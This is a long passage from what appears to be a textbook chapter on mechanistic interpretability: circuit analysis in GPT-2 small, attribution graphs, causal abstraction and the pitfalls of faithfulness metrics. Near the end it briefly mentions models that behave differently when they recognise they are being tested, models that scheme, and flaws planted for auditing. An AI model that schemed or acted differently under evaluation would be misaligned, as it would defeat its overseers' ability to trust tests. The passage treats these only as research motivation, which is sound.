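When the final output was the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of them, the name movers, gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

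The researchers then took the name movers' queries as the receiver, which led them to the four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject). When they patched the path from all four heads to those queries at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They next traced the S-inhibition heads' values back to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern, find the word "went" by its key, which contains information from the previous-token heads that the word before it was "John".

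Wang and colleagues also tested what information the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When the altered sentences had other names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When "Mary" and the first "John" had swapped places, it fell to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit. The signal therefore contains some information about which name to avoid, but more about which position to avoid.

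*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 correctly listed the name movers and the S-inhibition heads as parts of this circuit, but wrongly said that the S-inhibition heads suppress John's score directly. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced, these heads act through the name movers' queries. Holding those queries fixed would distinguish the two accounts, because only direct suppression would continue.

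To test how well the circuit's 26 heads work without the others, the researchers replaced the outputs of all the other heads with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names. These averages preserve the grammar of the sentence but not which name occurs twice. The logit difference was then about 3.1, or 87% of the full model's, and this is the circuit's reported faithfulness. But the test left all the MLP layers in place, and the model could not do the task when the researchers removed every MLP layer after the first. The 87% therefore depends on the MLP layers as well as the 26 heads, and the circuit does not explain what those layers do.

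The circuit suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model depends on noticing a repeated name, a second "Mary" should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. With an extra mention of "John" instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time. They acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also acknowledged that the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis had not covered.

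### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching on the damaged model showed that other heads had taken over their role. The researchers selected the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name movers. In the undamaged model, four of these behave much like weak name movers, two copy both names about equally, and the other two mainly attend to "John". After the removal, the negative name movers also reduced the logit difference less, and one of them began to increase it.

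Measuring a head's importance by removing it is difficult because other heads can compensate. Suppose the name movers contribute 3 points to the logit difference, and changes in other heads restore 2.8 points when the name movers are removed. Ablation will show a loss of 0.2 points, which is the correct drop in the network's performance but greatly understates what the name movers contribute when the network is intact. Path patching to the output holds the other heads fixed, so it shows the full 3 points. This is why path patching identified the name movers, even though the model could do almost as well without them.

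Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads might result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. They did not test this, and they said it was unclear what causes the compensation or how it works.

### Replacing the MLP layers

The indirect-object circuit explains where attention goes but not what the MLP layers do. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), splits the work of the MLP layers into features but takes the attention patterns as given. It analyses one prompt at a time, so researchers don't need a family of similar sentences.

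The method starts with a transcoder. Where a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, a transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts its output by way of sparse features. It therefore stands in for the layer's calculation, including the nonlinear step. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, the features and the predicted MLP output are

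a_ℓ = J(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

The matrices E and D are trained with the same kind of loss as a sparse autoencoder, and J sets any value below a learned threshold to zero.

Letting features write to many layers makes the resulting graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path through seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version moved them all to the first layer. This simplification can hide real interactions between features, since the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer.

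Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues built replacement models for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model then in commercial use. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not raise the figure.

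Agreement half the time is not enough for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model and make two changes to the replacement:

- At every layer and position, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. These differences are the error nodes, and they have no explanation of their own.
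- They freeze the attention patterns and the scale factors of the rescaling steps at their values from the original run.

The corrections guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the original model's output, so this match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

### The weight of an edge

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. With attention and rescaling frozen, everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t therefore has a simple weight:

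edge = (activation of s) × (effective connection from s to t)

The effective connection from s to t sums the contributions of all routes between them that do not pass through another feature. Some routes run directly along the residual stream. Others go through attention heads, which carry information between positions in proportion to their frozen attention weights.

In one example from *Circuit Tracing*, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" help activate features that promote each word's initial in the right position, and these help activate features that promote "DAG". The numbers below are invented to illustrate the input that one feature, "A as the second letter", might receive.

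| Source | Activation | Effective connection | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Analytics" feature | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| "in an acronym" feature | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "ordinary word comes next" feature | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 2.5 |

If the target's threshold is 1, the total of 2.5 exceeds it, so the feature's activation is 2.5. Removing the "Analytics" feature would leave 0.9, which is below the threshold, so the activation would fall by 2.5 to 0, even though the edge is only 1.6. Edges therefore don't always predict the effect of an ablation, although they add up exactly to the target's input.

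The connection of 0.4 is also specific to this prompt. Suppose one head carries the "Analytics" feature to the final position, and the connection is 0.5 times the head's attention weight. Here the weight is 0.8, which gives 0.4. On a prompt where the head attends to that word with a weight of 0.2, the connection is 0.1 and the edge shrinks from 1.6 to 0.4.

A complete graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute weights of the edges entering each node and scale them to sum to 1. In the table, "Analytics" accounts for 1.6 of the target feature's total input of 3.1, or 52%. If the target feature supplies half of the input to "DAG", the route from "Analytics" through the target feature to "DAG" has a strength of 26%. A node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its routes to the output, and the researchers keep the most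 influential nodes. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.

### From a graph to a tested claim

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group nodes that play the same role into supernodes. In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different letter cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt, so the three can form one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues grouped the nodes by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

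A graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test by changing that model's activations. They reversed the sign of every feature in a supernode and measured how the other supernodes changed. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA", as expected from the graph.

The same kind of test can show whether groups of features act in sequence or in parallel. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. In its graph, features from the words "plays" and "sport" promote sports in general, while features from Jordan's name promote basketball in particular. Suppressing either group greatly lowered the score for "basketball" but affected the other group much less, as expected if the two contribute separately. Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph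 had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the later feature of removing the earlier one.

All such graphs treat attention as frozen, so they don't explain why the model attended where it did. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes this answer, but it omits the interesting part, which is how an induction head finds what followed the earlier "Aunt". Likewise, a graph of the sentence about Mary and John could show "Mary" contributing to the answer, but it would omit the effect of the S-inhibition heads on the name movers' queries. Ameisen and colleagues report finding many prompts for which this limitation makes the graphs essentially useless.

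### Open models and automatic labels

Outside researchers cannot examine the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so independent checks must use other models. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source Python library on PyPI, computes and displays attribution graphs and lets users change features to test them, but it works only with models that already have transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100, a data-centre processor, would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 2 and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

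Once the transcoders exist, most of the work is reading the graphs. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that annotating one by hand can take one to two hours. They gave the task to GPT-5 mini. For graphs from the smaller Gemma model, GPT-5 mini described each feature using five texts that activate it and the output tokens it promotes. It then grouped the 50 most influential features, assigned the rest in batches, and reviewed the result. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one.

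Patel and colleagues compared these groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and then picked which of ten described features belonged to it. It chose correctly 67% of the time for the human-made groups and 81–83% of the time for automatic groups of similar size, where guessing would give 10%. The test favours the automatic method, though, because GPT-5 mini had formed the automatic groups from such descriptions. In another test, which involved recognising texts that activate a group's features, both kinds of group scored about 82%.

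A harder test used 100 questions that require identifying an intermediate place, such as Texas when the question asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The pipeline produced a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 cases. Switching those features off made the correct answer less probable, and doubling their activations made it more probable. These are simple questions with a known kind of intermediate step. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier studies had found. The pipeline also does not use the edges of the graph when it forms groups, so it names the parts of a circuit without considering how they are connected.

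Because annotation takes little effort, researchers can also search for mechanisms that nobody has thought to look for. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model select ten for human review, and judged two interesting. In one, the model under study completed "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. When they let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that it was planning ahead. The features may also have been active simply because the wording resembles other descriptions of river valleys, and the graph alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

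An automatic label for a feature is more convincing if it predicts the effect of an intervention. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) names features after the words on which they are most active across a set of related prompts. It then suppresses the features labelled with one entity, amplifies those labelled with another, and checks whether the model's answer moves towards the second. It applies the same procedure to features chosen only for their influence in the graph. If the labelled features do better, the effect is not only the result of changing influential features.

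### Tracing with neurons

Graphs can also use the model's own MLP neurons as nodes. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, building on the earlier finding that neuron circuits can be about as sparse as circuits of dictionary features. The method leaves the forward pass unchanged, so it needs no transcoder and the graph has no error nodes. To get linear edges, it treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant. If a neuron turns an input of 2 into an output of 1.5, for example, the method treats it as multiplying by 0.75. This is exact for the prompt being traced but can mislead about what would happen if the input changed. The method also ignores effects on queries and keys, so, like methods that freeze attention, it doesn't show how the model computes its attention patterns.

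ADAG groups neurons by their roles in the graph. For each neuron, it calculates how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate output. Neurons with similar profiles form a supernode. Arora and colleagues used these profiles rather than the words around the point where a neuron activates because, in a sample of 128 neurons per layer, the eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers.

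Researchers compared ADAG's automatic labels with human ones on questions about state capitals. They asked a language model to predict, from each group's label alone, which tokens activate the group and how the group affects the output. For activating tokens, the predictions correlated with the real values about equally well, averaging 0.78 with human labels and 0.77 with automatic ones. For effects on the output, the automatic labels scored 0.81 and the human ones 0.65. ADAG has an advantage over a person who writes one label, because it generates several candidates and keeps the one that scores best on this measure. The researchers still chose the number of groups by hand.

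## What the tests of a circuit can and cannot show

The statement that certain heads or features "carry out" a task usually combines several claims that need different evidence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: splitting a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. Validation is hard because an experiment can support one claim about a part while leaving a stronger one open.

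### Six claims and their tests

| Claim | Usual test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Train a probe to read it from the activations | Whether the network uses it |
| The network needs the part | Ablate the part and see whether performance falls | What the part contributes |
| The part is enough | Patch it into another run, or run the circuit with everything else ablated | Whether the network normally works this way |
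| The account is complete | Remove the same components from the circuit and from the whole network, and compare | Combinations that nobody has tried |
| No other account fits | Look for rivals and for an experiment that separates them | Rivals that nobody has thought of |
| The account holds for new inputs | Predict what happens on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit | Inputs that differ even more |

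A probe's score depends partly on how powerful the probe is. A simple classifier can use only information that is easy to extract from the activations, but a large one may compute the answer itself. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it scores almost as well on those, its original score is weak evidence about the network.

Being needed and being enough are separate properties of a part. Suppose a network answers correctly if either of two parts, A and B, is active. A is then enough for a correct answer but not needed, because B can replace it. If the network answers correctly only when both parts are active, each is needed but neither is enough.

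A circuit for the first network that includes only A would get a perfect faithfulness score, although it misses half of the mechanism. Removing A from both the circuit and the whole network exposes the omission, because the circuit then fails while the network still answers correctly through B. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. When they removed whole classes of attention heads, the circuit and the model responded similarly, but a search designed to find discrepancies found sets of heads whose removal affected the two differently.

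Faithfulness scores compare outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a match between outputs behavioural faithfulness and distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps of an explanation to match what the network computes at each layer. A program that looks up sums in a stored table and one that adds digit by digit can agree on every output, so telling them apart requires comparing their intermediate steps.

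Researchers also have to decide which inputs an account of a circuit should cover. The sentences used to study the indirect-object circuit came from 15 templates. New names in the same templates are a much easier test of the account than names in a legal contract or a play.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction states precisely what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Beckers and Halpern defined the concept in 2019, and Geiger and colleagues later applied it to neural networks. The algorithm is a set of variables, each calculated from earlier ones. A mapping assigns a part of the network to each variable and translates that part's activations into the variable's values. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same result as making the matching change in the network.

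In practice, researchers take the new values from another input. Let b be the base input, s the source input, V a variable of the algorithm A, and P the matching part of the network N. The two runs must then agree:

A(b, with V set to V(s)) = N(b, with P set to P(s))

V(s) is the value that the variable has when the algorithm runs on s, and P(s) is the part's activation when the network runs on s. The equation must hold for every pair of inputs, and also when the experimenter changes several variables at once. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tested interventions on which the algorithm's and the network's outputs agree. The right-hand side is ordinary activation patching, to which causal abstraction adds an explicit algorithm that predicts the result of each patch.

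In the strictest version, each variable has its own group of neurons. A looser version applies a reversible transformation, such as a rotation, to a layer's activations and assigns variables to the transformed coordinates. This allows for variables that the network stores along directions involving many neurons.

A small example is a task from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) whose input is a row of four items. The answer is "true" if the first two items match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. AABB and ABCD are therefore true, and AABC is false. One algorithm computes L, which is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, and then compares L with R, the same quantity for the second pair.

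Suppose that one layer of an invented network has two activations,

h₁ = L + R

h₂ = L − R

and that the network then outputs 1 − |h₂|, where 1 means true. Take AABB as the base, with activations (2, 0), and ABCD as the source, with activations (0, 0). The network outputs 1 for both. If the algorithm runs on the base with L taken from the source, it compares 0 with 1 and outputs 0. The experimenter looks for a part of the network that gives the same result.

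| Part taken from the source | Patched (h₁, h₂) | Network's output | Algorithm's output | Agreement over all 16 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| h₂ | (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| The direction h₁ + h₂ | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The 16 combinations pair each of the four settings of L and R in the base with each of the four in the source. Neither neuron alone does better than guessing. But h₁ + h₂ equals 2L and h₁ − h₂ equals 2R, so replacing the sum while keeping the difference changes only L. By the looser definition, the algorithm is a perfect abstraction of the network.

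Yet the network's output never depends on h₁. The value of h₂ is 0 whether both pairs match or neither does, and only h₁ distinguishes the two cases. The patch uses h₁ to determine how L should change, and then moves h₂ to a value that changes the output. Part of the perfect score therefore comes from information that the rest of the network does not use.

### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

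Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such patches can credit a part of a network with a job it does not do. To patch along a direction v of length 1, one changes the base activations to

h_patched = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

The patch can change the answer only if the activation along v differs between the two inputs and changing it can affect the output. But v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. One is a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but isn't used by anything later in the network. The other is a dormant direction, which could affect the output but has the same value on all the inputs.

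In their toy example, a network turns an input x into three activations (x, 0, x) and computes its output as 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first is disconnected from the output, and the second is connected but always 0. Suppose the base input is 3 and the source input is 5. Replacing the third activation with its source value gives (3, 0, 5) and an output of 5, which matches the network's output on the source input. But patching along the direction halfway between the first two units gives (4, 1, 3), and the output is again 2 + 3 = 5. This happens because the first unit's activation differs between the two inputs, and patching along this direction turns that difference into a nonzero activation in the second unit.

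Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. In the indirect-object circuit, a signal from the S-inhibition heads determines which of two positions the name movers avoid. They searched for this signal using distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patches along it have the desired effect. They searched in the residual stream between the two groups of heads and in an MLP layer at the same depth, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution.

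| What the researchers replaced | Reduction in the logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All activations in the MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

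A single direction in the MLP layer appeared to control almost half of the model's preference, even though replacing the whole layer slightly helped the model. Such directions are easy to find because the layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect. Makelov and colleagues argue that most MLP layers between two communicating components probably contain such an illusory direction. They also use dormant pathways to explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing weights in a layer where the model does not seem to store it.

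The third and fifth rows of the table show the results of their proposed check. The experimenter removes the part of the direction that cannot affect later computation, then repeats the patch. The effect mostly survives in the residual stream and mostly disappears in the MLP layer. In the four-item example, this check removes h₁ and leaves h₂, and agreement falls from 100% to 50%.

The word "illusion" is open to dispute. Makelov and colleagues concede that in their toy network the labels "illusory" and "faithful" depend on the choice of coordinates, since rotating the hidden layer can turn one direction into the other. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP layer with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the architecture. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that directions found by the search still let researchers predict and control the model. Both points can be right,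 because a patch along a dormant pathway controls the output but is poor evidence about how the model ordinarily produces it.

### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

Running a circuit alone might seem safer, because it tests all the parts together. But the experimenter has to decide what "alone" means. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

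- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components, single edges or complete paths from input to output
- what to put in place of an activation, such as zero, an average or a value from another input
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

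A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two had made the same six choices about how to test a circuit. These choices affect what a score means. If researchers repair a corrupted run by inserting the circuit's normal activations, the repaired signal can then pass through components outside the circuit. If they instead corrupt everything outside the circuit during a normal run, the signal has to stay inside the circuit.

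Their main case was the indirect-object circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had measured 87% faithfulness by ablating whole head outputs at particular token positions, replacing them with averages. Ablating edges instead of whole outputs raised the score. Ablating edges at specific positions most closely matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described, yet it gave a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model did. Ablating at every position lowered the score, and so did using values from single sentences instead of averages. The score also rose with the number of sentences averaged and depended on which name came first.

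The circuit's score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after dividing its logit difference by the full model's. Suppose that on two prompts the model's logit differences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3. Averaging first gives 1.65 / 2.05, or 80%. Dividing first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 188%. The real circuit's scores on individual prompts varied widely, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore average 87% and still behave quite differently from the model on many prompts.

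Some of these differences come from ambiguity about the task. Miller and colleagues studied small transformers that a program had compiled from known algorithms, so they knew how each one worked. One of these models computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. The only useful information that one of its edges carries is the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another input leaves the positions intact, so the edge seems unnecessary, but setting the activation to zero removes them and the model fails. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether tracking positions is part of the task.

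They draw the same conclusion about GPT-2 small. Zero ablation suits researchers who want the circuit to include the model's decision to output a name, while averaging over similar sentences suits those who want to explain only which name it chooses. They advise researchers to specify the ablation along with the circuit, to use edge ablations to test a circuit defined by edges, and to report the worst cases as well as the average.

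### Many accounts of one small network

Even if a circuit passes every version of these tests, other circuits could pass them too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how common this is by training networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. The first example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, which should be 1 when exactly one input is 1 (the XOR function). The algorithms "a or b, and not both" and "a without b, or b without a" both compute XOR, but through different intermediate steps.

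The researchers first listed the network's subnetworks and found 85 that computed XOR without errors when the rest of the network was removed. On average, the neurons in each of these circuits could be labelled as logic gates in 535.8 ways that agreed with the activations. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings with 100% accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

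Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of accounts, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

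These networks had a handful of neurons and at most four distinct noise-free inputs, which provided little evidence to distinguish one account from another. A language model receives far more varied inputs, and each additional kind of input could rule out some accounts. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers would still have to show that this happens. Rival algorithms are also a practical concern, because training does produce different algorithms for the same task, such as modular addition.

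Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one account in these experiments, and a difference of one neuron is a weak reason to prefer one algorithm to another. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter use of causal abstraction, in which an account has to cover every state of the network and give causal grounds for leaving out any component. They also recommend testing an explanation against several criteria at once. Researchers could instead stop requiring a single explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities and make the same predictions.

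### When the mapping does the work

Sutter and colleagues proved that causal abstraction has a deeper problem if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping between network and algorithm can be. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves it, for interventions built from real inputs. The assumptions are fairly mild:

- The possible inputs can be counted, as strings of text can.
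- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on a layer's activations uniquely identifying the input, so that a complicated enough mapping can compute any variable of any algorithm from them. The network passes the interchange test because the mapping itself contains the algorithm. The mapping takes one variable from the source input and the others from the base input, computes the algorithm's output, and selects activations from which the rest of the network produces that output.

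Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such a mapping can be learned from limited data, which a proof that it exists does not establish. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and an algorithm for the indirect-object task with one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with a nonlinear mapping, the algorithm matched models of every size before training, with 100% accuracy on held-out examples, even though those models had random weights and could not do the task.

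Simpler mappings were more informative, because powerful ones hid differences that an experimenter would want to find. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A mapping with eight nonlinear layers was almost perfect from the start of training, while linear mappings improved roughly as the model did and came close to perfect only when it was fully trained. In a small network trained on the task with four items, linear mappings located the two comparisons in the early layers and did much worse in the third, but nonlinear mappings did almost equally well in every layer.

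Restricting the search to linear mappings avoids the trivial result, but it assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some information is stored in other ways, and they know of no principled rule for how much complexity to allow. Researchers never settled the same question about probes, but they developed partial remedies. They can report accuracy for mappings of increasing complexity, penalise complicated mappings, and repeat the search on an untrained network. The untrained-network control also cast doubt on some dictionary features, and it would have immediately shown that the 100% score was trivial.

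### A microprocessor as a test case

All these problems arise even when the experimenter knows everything about a system's wiring. Jonas and Kording (2017) made this point in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with a design that engineers fully understand. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

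"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled a chip's transistors one at a time and found that losing some of them stopped only one of the video games from running. Each of these transistors performs a simple operation that happened to be critical for one game, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of other transistors tracked the brightness of the most recent pixel, although their function was not to represent brightness. The methods found plenty of structure in the data but did not recover how the chip is organised to process information.

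Full access to a network may not be enough to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that artificial networks are much easier to study than brains, because researchers can observe every activation exactly, repeat any experiment and intervene anywhere in the network, but they say that understanding remains elusive. Jonas and Kording had the same access to their simulated chip, and they meant their study to show that more data would not be enough.

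A better reply is that researchers can use this access for more informative experiments than removing one part at a time. Someone who suspects that a group of transistors adds two numbers can insert values from another calculation and check whether the sum changes as predicted. Another remedy for the problem seen with the chip is to try a method on systems whose design is already known before trusting it on others. The compiled transformers that Miller and colleagues used serve this purpose, although they are far simpler than trained language models.

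### How much circuit tracing covers

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they said, their findings covered only a small part of the model's mechanisms. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying, so the figure is not an estimate of how often the method succeeds in ordinary use. Their published examples also come from the more successful attempts.

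The largest replacement model agreed with Anthropic's 18-layer research model 50% of the time. This rate measures how well the features alone reproduce the model's output. Once error nodes are added, the graph matches that output exactly even if most of the influence passes through them, so agreement no longer measures how much the features explain.

Because the graphs freeze attention, they omit why a head attended where it did, and their predictions can fail when an intervention on a feature redirects attention in the real model. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) began to address this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. If features account for the residual stream at both positions, a head's attention score is a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a feature at one position with a feature at the other. Researchers can then identify which features drew the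 head's attention, but the graphs become much larger, since a single score has 10,000 terms when 100 features are active at each position.

### The pragmatic and ambitious programmes

By late 2025 researchers openly disagreed about whether to keep pursuing complete accounts. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had given up that goal and called its new programme pragmatic interpretability. The team proposed to start from a safety problem and choose a measurable task to stand in for it. It would then try the simplest method first, such as prompting the model, reading its chain of thought or training a probe, and use more elaborate tools only if that failed.

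Supporters of this programme argue that researchers can easily feel they have understood a network, and that a concrete task checks whether they have. They also think that partial understanding can be enough. One of the team's examples was the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic's researchers used steering to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested, then checked whether it behaved worse. The researchers did not need to explain the whole model for this to be useful.

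Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the other programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger. A programmer without one adds print statements and learns a little from each run, whereas a debugger can reveal several mistaken assumptions at once. This matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and thinks a technique is more likely to keep working, or at least to give warning before it fails, if researchers know why it works.

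Gao rejects the charge that ambitious interpretability research lacks feedback, because researchers can measure how small a circuit is and whether it still performs the task when they replace everything else in the network with averages. His group has also tried to make networks easier to explain by training transformers in which most weights are zero. The circuits it found for simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. But the measured size of a circuit depends on the ablation used to test it, and a different circuit may pass the same test. The sparse models are also much smaller and less capable than the language models people use.

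It is still a conjecture that complete accounts are attainable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the idea that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true. Méloux and colleagues cite results on how hard it is computationally to find circuits, which may put some explanations out of reach even if they exist. Cammarata's claim in 2026 that most neurons are already readable gave new hope to supporters of the ambitious programme. Nanda replied that one can understand part of a neuron's role without knowing the rest, and the same applies to circuits. Barez and colleagues include both programmes among six research orientations and say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the dangerous failures that other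 methods miss.

The two sides need the same experiments to establish different things. A team can catch a known kind of misbehaviour with a probe that works on new examples, even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. To rule out a harmful mechanism that has never been active, researchers would need a nearly complete account of the model, because they would have no examples of the behaviour to test against. Pragmatic researchers can create such examples by training a model to have a hidden flaw, and then ask another team to find it, though a flaw planted on purpose may be easier to detect than one that arose by itself.

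## Perception: from edges to objects and relations

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of colour values, and no single value can distinguish a car from a dog. To identify what the picture shows, the network has to turn these values into a description that its later layers can use. Barez and colleagues date modern efforts to study this process inside networks to 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of AlexNet, an early image classifier. They found edge detectors in its first layers and detectors for increasingly complex patterns in deeper ones. In 2020 and 2021, researchers studying InceptionV1, another image classifier, worked out how its weights build some of the later detectors from earlier ones.

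### How weights describe a curve

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same detectors at every place in the image. Each detector takes input from a small window of the previous layer, with a separate weight for each position in the window. An earlier detector therefore connects to a later one through a small grid of weights, which can specify where in the window the earlier detector has to be active.

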